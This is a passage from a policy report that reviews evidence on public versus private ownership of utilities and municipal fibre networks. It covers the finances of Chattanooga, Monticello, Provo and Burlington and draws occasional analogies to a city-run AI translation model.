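The increases in air violations are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals were in breach in a typical year and 5% were high-priority violators, so each increase amounts to roughly one more offender per hundred facilities. The analysis also combines power plants with hospitals and doesn't adjust for a plant's fuel or age, which could matter if public plants are older or burn more coal. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

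The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on violations because only the fines show a clear difference. Konisky and Teodoro still count the drinking water result as support because their data cover almost every large water system. That doesn't seem right, since even a complete count can show a difference that arose by chance.

The water results are stronger. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance with the drinking water law, but Konisky and Teodoro argue that the earlier figures broadly agree with their own after allowing for differences in method. States also under-report violations to the federal government, and if they are more lenient with public systems, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

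The monitoring result is the most relevant to AI. A water system commits a monitoring violation when its staff take too few samples, analyse them badly, report problems late or fail to tell the public. These failures depend mostly on management, whereas a health violation may come from a polluted river. A city that runs its own model would have similar duties, such as testing it, keeping records and telling residents about mistakes, and public bodies did worst at this sort of work. AI rules are newer and looser than water rules, so a regulator may have even less to enforce.

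Konisky said privatisation "could be a solution", but that governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015).

### Voters in place of a regulator

In Los Angeles, the mayor appoints the five commissioners who run the city's Department of Water and Power, and the city council confirms them. The neighbouring private company, Southern California Edison, needs the state's utility commission to approve its rates, as Legal Planet's *Who Should Own Our Electric Utilities?* (2023) explains. Most states exempt municipal electric utilities from state supervision altogether. Customers of municipal utilities therefore depend on elections far more than Edison's do, though Los Angeles voters don't directly elect the people who set the price.

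Boylan (2018), in *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, compared 339 investor-owned and 691 municipal utilities from 1990 to 2014 to see whether politicians use electricity prices to win elections. Private ownership did not take politics out of pricing. Investor-owned prices were 0.7% lower in years when the state elected a governor, and municipal prices were 0.5% lower in years when the city elected a mayor. The difference is too small to mean much, except in states that reporters rated as more corrupt, where investor-owned prices fell further.

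Boylan thinks this is because state regulation moves decisions further from the people they affect. City residents tend to want more similar things than residents of a whole state, and they know more about their officials, so a price cut before an election is less useful to those officials. This explanation may not fit a large, diverse city well.

Municipal utilities were slower to raise prices when costs rose. A rise of one cent per kilowatt-hour in energy costs made an investor-owned utility 11 percentage points more likely to raise household prices, and a municipal one 6 points more likely. For business customers, the figures were 37 and 17 points. Municipal utilities were also slower to cut prices when costs fell. The 2024 figures follow a period in which investor-owned rates rose more than twice as fast as public ones. If municipal utilities are still slow to adjust, some of today's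 gap may be due to increases they have not yet made.

None of this shows that residents pay much attention to who runs their utility. Boylan's data include the dates of mayoral elections, but not turnout, whether the incumbent had an opponent, or what happens where residents elect a separate utility board. A board member who runs unopposed has little to fear from an election, and low turnout would make it easier for a utility's own staff or a few large customers to choose the board. Customers who live outside the city limits can't vote for the mayor, and only a few states give regulators some control over what the city charges them.

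Voters can also have some influence on private utilities. Kwoka's 2002 study found lower prices in states that elect their utility commissioners than in states that appoint them. Someone who wants more democratic control of AI could take this as an argument for electing its regulators.

### Buying power together

The American Public Power Association counts 914 public utilities with between 11 and 2,000 customers, far too few to justify a modern power plant. Many of them belong to a joint action agency, a public body that several municipal utilities set up to build plants, buy shares in them or sign wholesale contracts on their behalf. Each town buys power from the agency and keeps its own wires, billing and retail prices. The association's total includes these agencies, so it slightly overstates the number of utilities that serve the public directly.

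The Florida Municipal Power Agency generated about 9 million megawatt-hours in 2024, more than the public utility that serves Omaha. According to the *Monthly FMPA Report* (2026), sent to a member city that February, gas supplied 74% of the agency's generation, coal 13% and nuclear power 6%, and a winter storm had pushed up the price of gas. The agency's board had approved its audited accounts and extended its financial adviser's contract.

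Kwoka found that private utilities had the cost advantage in generation and public ones in distribution. An agency shared by small towns fits this evidence well because it lets them generate power on a larger scale while still running their own distribution. Cities could do the same with AI by sharing the cost of computers and post-training while each one decides how to use the model and handles its own complaints. Data & Society's proposal to pool language data and staff is similar.

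Pooling complicates accountability. A resident who dislikes the agency's dependence on gas has to persuade a city council, whose representative must then persuade the agency's other members. A shared translation model would have the same problem, so a city would probably want the right to change its own copy.

### Why towns kept their utilities

All these studies compare towns with public and private utilities, which were not assigned by chance. The many towns that sold their utilities after the 1920s probably had the most expensive or worst-run plants. Comparing the remaining public utilities with private ones therefore makes public ownership look better than it would for a typical town.

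Koh, Berg and Kenny estimated that 83% of the utilities in their sample had the cheaper form of ownership for their circumstances. If that is right, buying out a private utility would raise costs in most towns that have one, so a town can't assume a buyout would give it the same prices as a neighbour with a public utility.

*Welfare-Maximising Investors?* (Meade and Söderberg, 2017) treats a utility's ownership as depending on how much its customers care about quality. If so, good service at a customer-owned utility might partly reflect demanding customers, who could have got good service from a private company too.

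Price comparisons can also understate the benefit of public ownership. Kitchens and Jaworski think the threat of a buyout kept private prices down in the 1930s, which would narrow the gap between public and private prices.

Statistical adjustments can't fully solve these problems, because researchers don't observe everything that led a town to sell or keep its utility. Following utilities before and after a change of owner would help, but the utilities in Boylan's 1990–2014 sample didn't change ownership type. Comparing towns that narrowly voted to take over their private utility with towns that narrowly voted against it would be better still, though there have probably been too few recent takeovers to do this well.

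## Financial and economic studies of municipal broadband

A city fibre network can lose its customers, and in that respect broadband is a closer guide to AI than electricity is. Most residents can already buy internet service from a cable or telephone company, so the city has to persuade each household to sign up.

Whether a network covers its costs is a separate question from whether residents benefit, but people on both sides of the debate tend to confuse the two. In the hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, a second network lost $1.2 million a year while residents saved $4.8 million on their bills.

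### How a city pays for fibre

A fibre network costs tens of millions of dollars before it has many customers. Few cities have that much cash, so most borrow it by selling bonds. A city repays a general obligation bond from its taxes. It repays a revenue bond only from the project's income, so in principle investors take the loss if the project fails.

For *Municipal Fiber in the United States*, Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger (2021) collected the accounts and financing documents of 15 networks. The debts usually ran for 20 to 25 years, about as long as the cables should last, though the electronics wear out in 12 to 18. Cities typically paid only interest for the first three to five years, which gave the networks time to find customers. All the bonds that first paid for these networks were revenue bonds, though three cities used leases or similar contracts instead. Every city kept its network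 in a type of account used for services expected to cover their costs from customers, and some promoted their networks as sources of surplus money.

### Measuring cash

Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues judge a network by its cash flow rather than its profit. Accountants spread the cost of construction over the life of a network, so it can look profitable in a year when it can't pay its bills. Cash flow counts money when it is received or spent. For each year, the researchers add new borrowing to the cash from operations, then subtract debt repayments and spending on cables and equipment. They keep a running total from the day the city first borrowed. If the total drops below zero, the network has needed money from somewhere else.

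In 2008, Monticello, Minnesota, a town of about 5,000 homes, gave a forecast to the investors who lent it $26.4 million. The figures below are rounded and in millions of dollars.

| Year | Operations | Construction and equipment | Borrowing, less principal repaid | Net for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 | +13.7 | 13.7 |
| 2009 | −2.0 | −3.6 | 0 | −5.6 | 8.1 |
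| 2010 | −0.5 | −2.4 | 0 | −2.9 | 5.2 |
| 2011 | +0.4 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | +0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.3 | 5.1 |
| 2013 | +1.6 | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 5.4 |
| 2014 | +1.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.3 | 6.6 |
| 2015 | +2.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +1.4 | 8.1 |

The network was going to lose money on operations for three years and live on the unspent part of the loan. From 2012 it would bring in more than it spent. (The borrowing column leaves out interest, so the operating figures presumably already allow for it.)

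Monticello had a $4.7 million deficit instead of the forecast $8.1 million surplus. It had 1,487 internet customers in 2015, compared with a forecast of 2,543, and collected $10.6 million over the eight years, compared with a forecast of $37.7 million. Yoo and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to too few customers. That explanation fits Lafayette, Louisiana, which also published a forecast, but it only partly accounts for Monticello's shortfall. Monticello had 42% fewer customers than forecast, and its revenue per customer was 52% below forecast. A price war could have reduced revenue per customer, and residents would have benefited from the lower prices.

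Yoo and colleagues also calculate a best case, which compares the cash from operations with the original cost and ignores how the city actually borrowed and what it later spent on equipment. They discount later cash because the city pays interest while it waits. At Monticello's rate of about 6.7% a year, the $2.2 million forecast for 2015 is worth $1.4 million. The project's net present value is the sum of these discounted amounts minus the original cost, and the network breaks even when that value reaches zero. Even if the forecast had come true, Monticello would have been $24.4 million short of breaking even at the end of 2015. It would then have needed about $1.5 million a year in discounted cash to break even by 2031, when the debt fell due. Yoo and colleagues thought that amount reasonable.

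### Fifteen networks through 2019

Yoo and colleagues counted 88 municipal fibre networks operating in 2011 and studied the 15 that published complete, separate accounts up to 2019 or until they closed or changed hands. For a fair comparison, the study removed transfers from other city funds and treated every network as if it still had its original debt, so refinancing or defaulting couldn't improve a city's result.

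| Network | Running total by 2019, $ million | Average yearly cash flow 2017–19, $ million | On track to repay the original debt on time? | On track in the best case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattanooga, TN | +68.6 | +22.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Wilson, NC | −4.7 | +0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Clarksville, TN | −23.2 | +1.3 | No | Yes |
| Lafayette, LA | −44.6 | +0.7 | No | Yes |
| Jackson, TN | +1.6 | −1.0 | No | Yes |
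| Tullahoma, TN | −0.2 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| Morristown, TN | −14.6 | −0.9 | No | Yes |
| Windom, MN | −2.0 | +0.02 | No | No |
| Pulaski, TN | −3.3 | −0.5 | No | No |
| Monticello, MN | −16.7 | −1.8 | No | No |
| Salisbury, NC | −24.5 | −3.2 | No | No |
| UTOPIA (several Utah cities) | −159.3 | −14.4 | No | No |
| Burlington, VT | −32.1 | Sold | No | No |
| Provo, UT | −9.8 | Sold | No | No |
| Dunnellon, FL | −8.6 | Sold | No | No |

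None of the 15 networks kept its running cash total above zero throughout, so none was solvent in the short run without outside cash or debt relief. This is a strict test, which Tullahoma failed by $0.2 million and UTOPIA by $159.3 million. Thirteen networks (87%) were not on track to repay their original debt on time, and eight (53%) were not on track even in the best case. Ten had either lost cash on average over the last three years or passed out of city ownership at a loss. Yoo and colleagues count eleven in their conclusion, but their figures support ten.

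The accounts also fit the theory of soft budgets. Thirteen networks received outside money, including some tax money in six cases. Ten of the 15 had declined to back their debt with their taxing power, yet three of those ten (Burlington, Monticello and Salisbury) spent general funds on their networks. Monticello defaulted and then paid for the settlement with general obligation bonds, which moved part of the loss from investors to taxpayers.

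A promise that an AI service will pay for itself would be even riskier than the same promise about broadband, so a city would do better to fund a translation model from taxes from the start, as it does interpreters.

### The dispute over the 2017 version

Yoo and Pfenninger released an earlier version in 2017 that covered 20 networks from 2010 to 2014. Penn Law, Yoo's law school, announced that 11 of the 20 did not generate enough cash to cover their current operating costs. Of the other nine, five would have needed more than 100 years to recover their costs and two 61 to 65 years, according to the Free State Foundation's *New Paper Shows Economic Consequences of Municipal Fiber Projects* (2017). Yoo is on that foundation's board of academic advisers.

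Mitchell (2017) gave the most detailed reply in *Correcting Community Fiber Fallacies*. He works at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for municipal networks and runs the Community Networks map. His main objection was that the networks were too young to judge. Seven of the 20 had not finished their core network or had been in business for less than two years, and four more had been in business for three years or less. Connecting a home in Chattanooga cost about $1,000, and the city added some 60,000 subscribers in those years. It therefore spent nearly $60 million up front on connections, which made its finances look worse at first than if it had signed up nobody.

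Mitchell also found that Yoo and Pfenninger had wrongly assumed that Chattanooga, Lafayette and Wilson owed a large final payment on their debts, and had included a cable network in Fayetteville, Tennessee, that was not fully fibre. City-owned electric utilities use the fibre to run their grids, and Mitchell doubted that the calculations credited the networks for this.

New America's *Christopher Yoo's Municipal Broadband Report Misleads on Viability* (2017) argued that 20 networks out of 88 was a small sample and that cash flow is only one way to judge a business. Brookings' *New report swings and misses on communities and next generation broadband* rejected solvency as the test, arguing that cities also build museums, airports and convention centres without expecting them to break even.

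In *Point, Counterpoint*, Yoo and Pfenninger accepted the two factual corrections but little else. They wrote that they had used every network with usable data and that the networks were between 0 and 12 years old. They said they had counted only the benefits in the audited accounts because anything else would be conjecture. Mitchell had pointed out that large cable and telephone companies support the university centre that Yoo directs. Yoo and Pfenninger replied that corporate interests had not supported the study.

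The 2021 version addresses many of these criticisms. It drops Fayetteville and the nonexistent final payments. The youngest network in it first took on debt in 2011, so none of the networks were new by 2019. Net present value, the measure Mitchell criticized most, now gives the more favorable result, with seven networks passing that test and only two passing the one based on actual cash.

The study's critics were right about individual networks, though. The 2017 version implied that Chattanooga and Wilson would never break even, but by 2019 Chattanooga had done so and Wilson was on course to do so in about six years. New America reported that Wilson's manager had predicted in 2015 that the city would repay its loan by about 2024, a much better forecast than the study's.

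The objection about the sample still applies, and is a little stronger now that the sample is 15. Yoo and colleagues argue that the sample favours municipal fibre, since their cities are larger and denser than the typical city with a municipal network. But the sample also lost Bristol, Tennessee, which by Mitchell's account had already paid off the debt on its telecommunications services. The deadline is also debatable. Clarksville would need 18 years to break even and has 14 years left on its original debt, but a city whose cables still work could reasonably borrow again for the last four. Some figures are still inconsistent, such as UTOPIA's first borrowing, which is $185 million in one place and $85 million in another, though UTOPIA fails with either figure.

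Mitchell notes that cities with electric utilities already have billing systems, repair trucks and residents' trust. All seven networks that pass the best-case test belong to such cities. Burlington and Provo also have electric utilities, so owning one does not guarantee that a network will succeed.

The comparison leaves out private fibre companies. Google Fiber had cut its staff and stopped expanding by 2017, so fibre was evidently a hard business for private owners too. The data also end before the pandemic made fast home internet more valuable.

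Brookings' argument that solvency is the wrong test is only partly right, because the cities' own documents show that they expected to break even, and it is fair to hold them to that. But Yoo and colleagues accept that the accounts leave out the benefits, which a cost-benefit analysis has to count.

### Prices and jobs

Cheaper internet is the most direct benefit a network could bring. Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl (2018), in *Community-Owned Fiber Networks*, compared advertised prices for the cheapest plan that met the federal definition of broadband, which was then 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. They started with 40 community-owned networks and could compare prices in 27 places. The community network was cheaper in 23 of them, by as much as 50%, and more expensive in four, according to Telecompetitor, a trade news site. Community networks also generally did not offer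 low introductory prices that rise sharply after a few months.

ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, objected that the 25-megabit floor excludes cheap, slow plans, since many telephone lines reach only 10 or 20 megabits. That matters to a household that wants the smallest possible bill, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between plans of similar speed. In a May 2026 brief, the James Madison Institute, which opposes government networks, cites a review by the economist George Ford to argue that city prices are at best comparable to private ones. The institute adds that residents may pay more once taxes and electricity rates are included. The accounts of Burlington and Monticello show that this is sometimes true.

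Talbot and colleagues compared prices within each town, so they couldn't tell what the private company would have charged if the city had stayed out. If that company cuts its price to match the city's, everyone in town gains, but the survey shows no difference. Kitchens and Jaworski suspected that private electricity prices fell in the same way in the 1930s. Some of the 13 places without a comparison had no private company offering comparable service, and residents there may have gained the most.

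The Brookings commentary cites an estimate that the price of a 100-megabit plan falls by $27 a month when very fast service arrives. If all of Monticello's 5,000 or so homes saved that much, they would save $1.6 million a year, slightly less than the network's recent cash deficit of $1.8 million. Not every home buys such a plan, so the town probably still had a net loss after counting these savings, but a much smaller one than the network's accounts alone show.

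The evidence on jobs is weaker. New America credits Lafayette's network with more than 2,000 jobs but doesn't estimate how many would have come anyway. *Do Municipal Broadband Networks Stimulate or Crowd Out Private Investment* (Singer 2018) compares job growth between 2010 and 2013 in American counties with public and private networks. Private employment grew by 0.96% to 1.00% a year in counties where a city network offered more than 25 megabits per second, compared with an average of 1.17%. Singer, who has consulted for several internet providers, reads this as support for the view that city networks discourage private investment.

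The data are too weak to support that reading. There were only 34 such counties, Singer didn't adjust for any differences between them and the rest, and struggling towns may be the ones most likely to build a network, as he acknowledges. Better-designed studies find neither harm nor benefit. Singer cites a 2014 dissertation by Brian Deignan that used 23 years of data on urban areas and found no significant effect on private employment. The Technology Policy Institute's *Study Looks for Economic Effects of Municipal Broadband, Finds None* describes a study by Sarah Oh that compared towns, accounted for their demographic and economic differences, and found no economic effects.

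### A simulated ban on city networks

A public network may crowd out private fibre, but the prospect of one may also prompt a company to build early to deter the city from building its own. Researchers can't observe what companies would have built under different rules, so Wilson (2025), in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment*, modelled the market and simulated changes to its rules.

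Wilson, an economist at Pomona College, first estimated demand, meaning how much households will pay for a faster connection and how readily they switch when prices change. These estimates give the consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. A household that would pay $90 for a plan and gets it for $60 has a surplus of $30.

Wilson then built a model in which private companies and cities decide over time whether to enter a market and whether to build fibre, each taking into account what the others may do. The companies want profit, while the cities, according to an early draft (Wilson 2016), want some combination of profit and residents' welfare.

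Wilson also reran the model with a ban on public entry. Over ten years, the ban cost consumers and city networks a combined $27 billion and gave private companies $23 billion more. Most of the effect was therefore a transfer from residents and cities to companies, and the net loss to the country was $4 billion, or only about $3 a year per household.

Wilson also found that cities crowd out more private fibre than they induce, so the ban increased private fibre but still hurt consumers. Both can be true because if a city builds the network that a company would have built, private investment falls, but residents still get fibre and probably a lower bill.

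The estimates have changed a lot over the years. In the 2016 draft, a ban in 30 states cost consumers $1.11 billion over 20 years. In Pomona College's *Q&A*, an interview from the time of President Biden's infrastructure plan, Wilson said that about one in five city networks had displaced private fibre that would have arrived within 20 years, and that the threat of public entry had prompted another 1.7 private upgrades for every city network. By those figures, early defensive investment had a much larger effect than displacement, the opposite of the published result. Consumers lose from a ban in both the draft and the published paper, so that finding deserves more confidence than the size of the loss or the effect on private fibre.

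### Boston with a city network

In *Dynamic Competition in Networked Markets* (2025), Zou, a Harvard researcher, simulated competition between internet providers in the Boston area from 2015 to 2019. Comcast's cable network reached every neighbourhood, Verizon was extending its fibre, and a smaller company, RCN, sold both. Zou used millions of internet speed tests to work out which plans people had chosen. She then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to predict how the companies would expand and upgrade.

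In one simulation, the city takes Verizon's place with the same costs and the same starting network. The city sets prices and speeds as a private company would, but extends the fibre wherever that adds most to the combined welfare of fibre customers and providers. Other simulations bar RCN from the market or require network owners to lease their lines to new competitors. The table shows the change from the simulated baseline.

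| Policy | Homes with fibre access | Cable companies' investment | Consumer surplus | Total surplus (consumers and providers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City network in place of Verizon | +8.0% | −8.9% | −0.5% | +0.6% |
| RCN barred | −10.7% | −10.2% | −7.8% | −13.3% |
| Leasing at fees like Britain's | −9.7% | −20.1% | +12.3% | +13.8% |
| Leasing at the fees Zou prefers | −9.3% | −9.9% | +14.3% | +17.9% |

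Zou writes in the abstract that municipal fibre "ultimately reduces total welfare", but her results show a small rise, because providers gain slightly more than consumers lose. Both changes are tiny, which suggests that replacing Verizon with the city made almost no difference overall.

The distribution of the gains matters more. The city extends fibre to thinly populated neighbourhoods, where incomes tend to be higher. The cable companies face less pressure to offer fast service, so they invest less and cut speeds, which hurts the poorer households that stay on cable. The city in Zou's model considers only the welfare that comes from fibre. A real council would also hear from cable customers, though it might not act on their concerns.

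Zou's municipal network is also unusual because it replaces a private provider, whereas all 15 in the study by Yoo and colleagues were added to markets that already had one. Her simulation without RCN suggests that an extra competitor is worth a great deal to consumers, so a city that entered alongside Verizon might have done much better, though she didn't test that.

In the leasing results, regulation that forces companies to share their lines helps consumers far more than public fibre does, even though fewer homes get fibre. That gives some indirect support to the equal-terms rule that Sitaraman and Pascal want for AI companies, but barely changes the case for public ownership.

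### Where a private company would not have built

Other studies of crowding out disagree, including two by the economist Ford. His *Does Municipal Supply of Communications Crowd-Out Private Communications Investment* used data from Florida and found strong evidence that public investment in communications networks increased entry by competing firms. Ford (2016), published by a conservative policy group, argued that subsidised city networks act as a "poison pill" for private investment. The later paper relies mostly on economic reasoning rather than measured outcomes. Ford has also worked as a consultant on municipal communications.

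They may be about different companies. A public network can help small firms that lease capacity on it and still discourage a large firm from building its own.

Connolly, a professor at Duke University, studied Illinois neighbourhoods with two internet providers. The average chance that a third would enter was 46%, but 32% if one of the two was municipal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Municipal and Co-Op ISPs Raise ‘Anti-Competitive Concerns,’ Says Duke Professor*. Cities may well build where companies see little profit, which could explain much of the difference.

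The Benton Institute's *Your City Wants To Be In The Broadband Business* is a discussion among Ford, Wilson and the economist Robert Seamans. Singer, the moderator, suggested they might at least agree about the extreme cases, with a city network adding little where two fast networks already compete and having almost no private investment to crowd out where there are none. The financial studies provide little evidence about places with no fast network, because every network that Yoo and colleagues examined competed with an existing provider.

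The market for Cape Verdean Creole translation is nearly empty. If Boston built a translator, Google would have no service in that language to withdraw, and the only firms at risk would be small vendors that might otherwise have sold the city a translator.

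## Case histories of public networks and utilities

Chattanooga still owns a thriving fibre network, while Provo sold its network to Google for a dollar. Averages can't explain the difference, but the nine cases below, five from broadband and four from electricity, partly do.

These cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. *How Does High-Speed Broadband Benefit a Community?* (Lobo 2025) reports that Chattanooga's fibre and related projects drew about 3,400 articles, blog posts and radio items between 2010 and 2024, and lists this coverage among the network's benefits. Opponents also select their cases. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *GON Proponents Paint False, Rosy Picture of Taxpayer-Funded Broadband Networks* recalls that the group picked Monticello for a 2020 report on failed networks. A small town whose network roughly covers its costs is of little use to either side.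 The cases are therefore better evidence of how public ownership lasts or ends than of how often each happens.

| Case | Owner | Financing | Opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattanooga, Tennessee (fibre) | The city's electric utility, EPB | $396 million, including a $111.6 million federal grant | Cable industry lawsuits, which failed | Still public, with over 132,000 customers |
| Longmont, Colorado (fibre) | The city, which also owns its electric utility | $45.3 million bond, approved in 2013 | Cable industry campaigns before two votes | Still public, with over 28,000 customers; bond due in 2029 |
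| Monticello, Minnesota (fibre) | The city | $26.4 million in revenue bonds, 2008 | The telephone company's lawsuit, then its new network and rivals' price cuts | Default in 2012; still public |
| Provo, Utah (fibre) | The city until 2008 and briefly again before 2013 | $39.5 million in bonds, 2004 | Cable and telephone companies, which backed limits in state law | Sold to Google for $1 in 2013 |
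| Burlington, Vermont (fibre) | The city until 2019 | $33.5 million lease, plus about $17 million of city cash | Competition from Comcast; later the city's own lender | Sold for $30.8 million |
| Winter Park, Florida (electricity) | The city since 2005 | About $50 million in revenue bonds | The private utility, in court and before the vote | Still public |
| Boulder, Colorado (electricity) | Xcel Energy throughout | A local tax, which paid for legal and planning work | Xcel, in campaigns, courts and regulatory hearings | Abandoned in 2020 |
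| Maine (electricity) | Two private utilities throughout | Bonds, had the plan passed | About $40 million of utility campaign money | Rejected in 2023 |
| Vero Beach, Florida (electricity) | The city until 2018 | Customers' bills, with long-term shares in jointly owned power plants | The city's own customers | Sold for $185 million |

### Chattanooga

The Tennessee legislature created EPB in 1935, so the utility had 70 years of experience with billing and repairs when it began planning a fibre network in 2005. It first wanted the fibre to connect the sensors and automatic switches of a "smart" electric grid. The same cables could carry internet service, and by 2010 they covered the city and the surrounding county.

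Ford (2026), in *When Narratives Replace Evidence*, breaks down the cost of EPB's network as $111.6 million from the federal stimulus, $229 million from the electric utility, which he calls a subsidy, and $50 million in loans from the same utility. Yoo and colleagues describe the arrangement more neutrally, saying that the electric division carried the debt for building the network and the internet division paid a charge for the capacity it used. On either description, electric customers bore much of the risk. If few households had bought internet service, EPB would still have had a use for the fibre and electricity revenue to repay the debt.

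Early studies estimated that 30% to 35% of homes and businesses would have to subscribe for the investment to break even. EPB passed 35% within three years, and by 2025 it served 70% of homes. EPB's *Chattanooga 250* (2026) reports that the communications business has more than 132,000 customers and $190 million in revenue. When television prices rose in 2026, EPB (2026) told customers that it had not raised home internet prices since the 2009 launch.

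Government Technology reported that Ford, a long-standing critic, once put the federal subsidy at $2,000 per customer. Customer numbers have grown since then, which brings the stimulus grant down to about $850 each. That is still a lot of money, and most cities can't expect a similar grant.

People who never bought EPB's internet service have benefited too. Community Networks' *EPB Fiber Today* credits the smart grid with a 7% cut in power rates. On 10 November 2026 the city council voted unanimously to let EPB borrow up to $150 million more for the electric grid (Boan, 2026, *Chattanooga approves $150M in bonds for EPB grid expansion and improvement*). The utility has kept its political support through several changes of mayor.

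### How much Chattanooga gained

Community Networks' *Chattanooga's Municipal Fiber Network Has Delivered $5.3 Billion in Community Benefits* summarises the best-known estimate of the network's value, which is $5.3 billion since 2011, along with 10,420 jobs. The estimate comes from a study by Lobo, a finance professor at the local university, and William Plank, who works for EPB, the utility that funded the study. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga reports that Lobo told the utility's board he prefers to underestimate.

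Internet service accounts for $3.9 billion of the total, and $3.7 billion of that comes from a model of the county's economy. The model starts with the internet division's revenue and adds about 67 cents per dollar for later spending by suppliers and employees. The result reflects how much business EPB does, but it is a poor measure of how much better off residents are because it counts their internet bills as a benefit. Without EPB, many of them would have paid Comcast or AT&T instead, and some of that money would also have stayed in the county.

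Consumer surplus is a better measure. Lobo and Plank estimate that a typical household values EPB's service at about $69 a month more than it pays, or $98 million a year across nearly 119,000 households. Their 15-year total includes this annual figure only once, which understates the benefit. But they also compare EPB's service with having no such service, which overstates the benefit because many households could by now buy a fast connection from another provider. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

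Ford's objection to the jobs figure is convincing. It rests on an earlier paper that Lobo co-wrote about Tennessee counties that gained fast broadband. Unemployment there fell by an average of 0.26 percentage points, but nearly all of the effect was in rural counties. In urban counties the effect was 0.07 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The benefit study applied the 0.26-point average to Chattanooga's county, which is urban.

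Ford's own test is less informative than he suggests. He compared employment in Chattanooga's county until 2019 with that of a weighted mix of other Tennessee counties, which had followed the same path before 2011. Employment in Chattanooga's county was 3,749 jobs lower than in the mix. But his statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 17,000 jobs either way, so the test could have missed a gain of 10,000.

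*The Rewards of Municipal Broadband* (Ford and Seals, 2021), an earlier and stronger study, used census data on individual workers and found no labour market gains from Chattanooga's network. The same method detected the jobs from a new car factory nearby, so it could find a large effect. Chattanooga probably got cheap, fast internet and a more reliable grid without a noticeable rise in employment.

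A city that runs an AI model will want to know whether the model was worth the money. The city would do better to hire an outside evaluator and agree on the method before the results come in.

### Longmont

Longmont, a city of about 98,000 people north of Denver, owns its electric utility. Colorado law required a local vote before the city could sell internet service. Voters refused permission in 2009, after a campaign the cable industry paid for, and granted it in 2011. In 2013 they approved a $45.3 million bond to build the network, NextLight, which connected its first customer in November 2014.

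By February 2025 NextLight had more than 28,000 customers, about 60% of the homes and businesses in Longmont and about two thirds of those its network reached. The City of Longmont's *NextLight now serving 28,000+ customers* gives the share as roughly two thirds of Longmont, but Community Networks' *Longmont Colorado's Nextlight Network Hits 28,000 Subscriber Milestone* reports that the network reached only about 90% of the city's 47,000 homes and businesses. Either share is high for a network that, according to Community Networks' *NextLight in Longmont, Colorado Expands Beyond City Borders*, competes with two large private providers. The city expects to repay the bond on time in 2029.

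Complete Colorado, a news site that has been sceptical of the project, points out that NextLight quickly went about $7 million over the budget voters had seen and had to borrow more. It adds that electricity customers would face higher rates if the network failed, whether or not they used it. That is true, and it is probably also one reason lenders trusted the city.

### Monticello

Monticello's government started a network because it couldn't persuade TDS, the local telephone company, to offer faster internet. In 2007, 74% of voters supported the plan. The city then sold $26.4 million of unrated revenue bonds paying more than 6.5% interest, according to The Bond Buyer's *Minnesota City Issuing Bonds to Close Chapter on Telecom Default*.

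A TDS subsidiary sued to have the bonds declared void. It lost, but Community Networks' *Monticello Lawsuit Saga Over; MN Supreme Court Declines Review* estimates that the case delayed the city by about 362 days. TDS used the time to install the upgrade that residents had originally wanted, according to MPR News' *Bondholders set to take big loss on Monticello broadband project* (2013). When the city's service opened in 2010, it had to compete with a newly improved rival, and private companies were cutting prices to keep customers. By 2012 only about 10% of residents had signed up, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

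The city owns a liquor business, and for a year it lent the network some of the profits to help pay the debt. The city stopped lending in 2012, and the network defaulted that July. Investors accused the city of hiding how much damage the lawsuit could do, which the city denied. Under the settlement, the city paid them $5.75 million, or 22 cents on the dollar. Another $2 million held in trust brought their recovery to about 29 cents. The city still expected to spend $450,000 to $600,000 a year of liquor profits on keeping the network open.

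The network is still open. The city owns it and a private partner runs it, as the city administrator explained in a podcast interview (Community Networks, *Transcript*). Trottier (2025) tells residents in a city notice, *City Council Highlights December 8, 2025*, that they can watch council meetings on the city's network, TDS or Charter.

Monticello's residents got most of what they had voted for, much of it from the company that had turned them down. Something similar could easily happen in Boston. If Google added Cape Verdean Creole to its translator a month after the city launched its own, the city's model might have few users, but residents would be well served and the council could reasonably call that a success.

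### Provo and Burlington

Provo borrowed $39.5 million in 2004 for a network called iProvo. Utah law kept the city from selling service directly to households, so private companies dealt with the customers while the city carried the debt. Too few people signed up. In 2008 the city sold the network for $40.6 million to Broadweave, a small company that was to pay by taking over the bond payments. Broadweave fell behind, and the city took the network back.

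Google bought iProvo, the city-built fiber network in Provo, Utah, for $1 in 2013 and promised to upgrade it and provide free basic service for seven years. The city remained responsible for the network's bonds, which ran until 2026, and households paid about $5 a month towards them on their utility bills. Residents got good internet service, but they would have paid much less for it if the city had waited for Google. Nobody could have known that Google would come when Provo started the project in 2004.

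Burlington financed its network, Burlington Telecom, through a $33.5 million lease with Citibank. When the money ran short, city officials covered the gap with about $17 million from the city's pooled cash. The state licence required the network to repay such advances within two months, but it did not. Most residents learned about the transfers only in 2009, after the network had spent the money.

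The next year the city stopped paying Citibank. Yoo and colleagues point out that both Burlington and Monticello stopped paying just before principal repayments were due to begin. Citibank sued, and the credit rating agency Moody's eventually cut Burlington's rating to one step above junk, which made the city's other borrowing more expensive. The city settled for $10.5 million in 2014 with help from a local investor, on terms that led to a sale. The council turned down a bid from a residents' cooperative, and Schurz Communications, an Indiana company, bought the network for $30.8 million in 2019.

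Burlington is the clearest failure of accountability among the nine. Voters owned the network and could remove the mayor, but for more than a year they didn't know there was anything to object to. The mayor did not run again in 2012. A city that pays for an AI model out of a general technology budget could hide the model's cost from voters just as easily.

### Taking over a private electric utility

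A city that takes over an electric grid also gets the grid's customers, so the hard part is buying the grid from an owner who doesn't want to sell.

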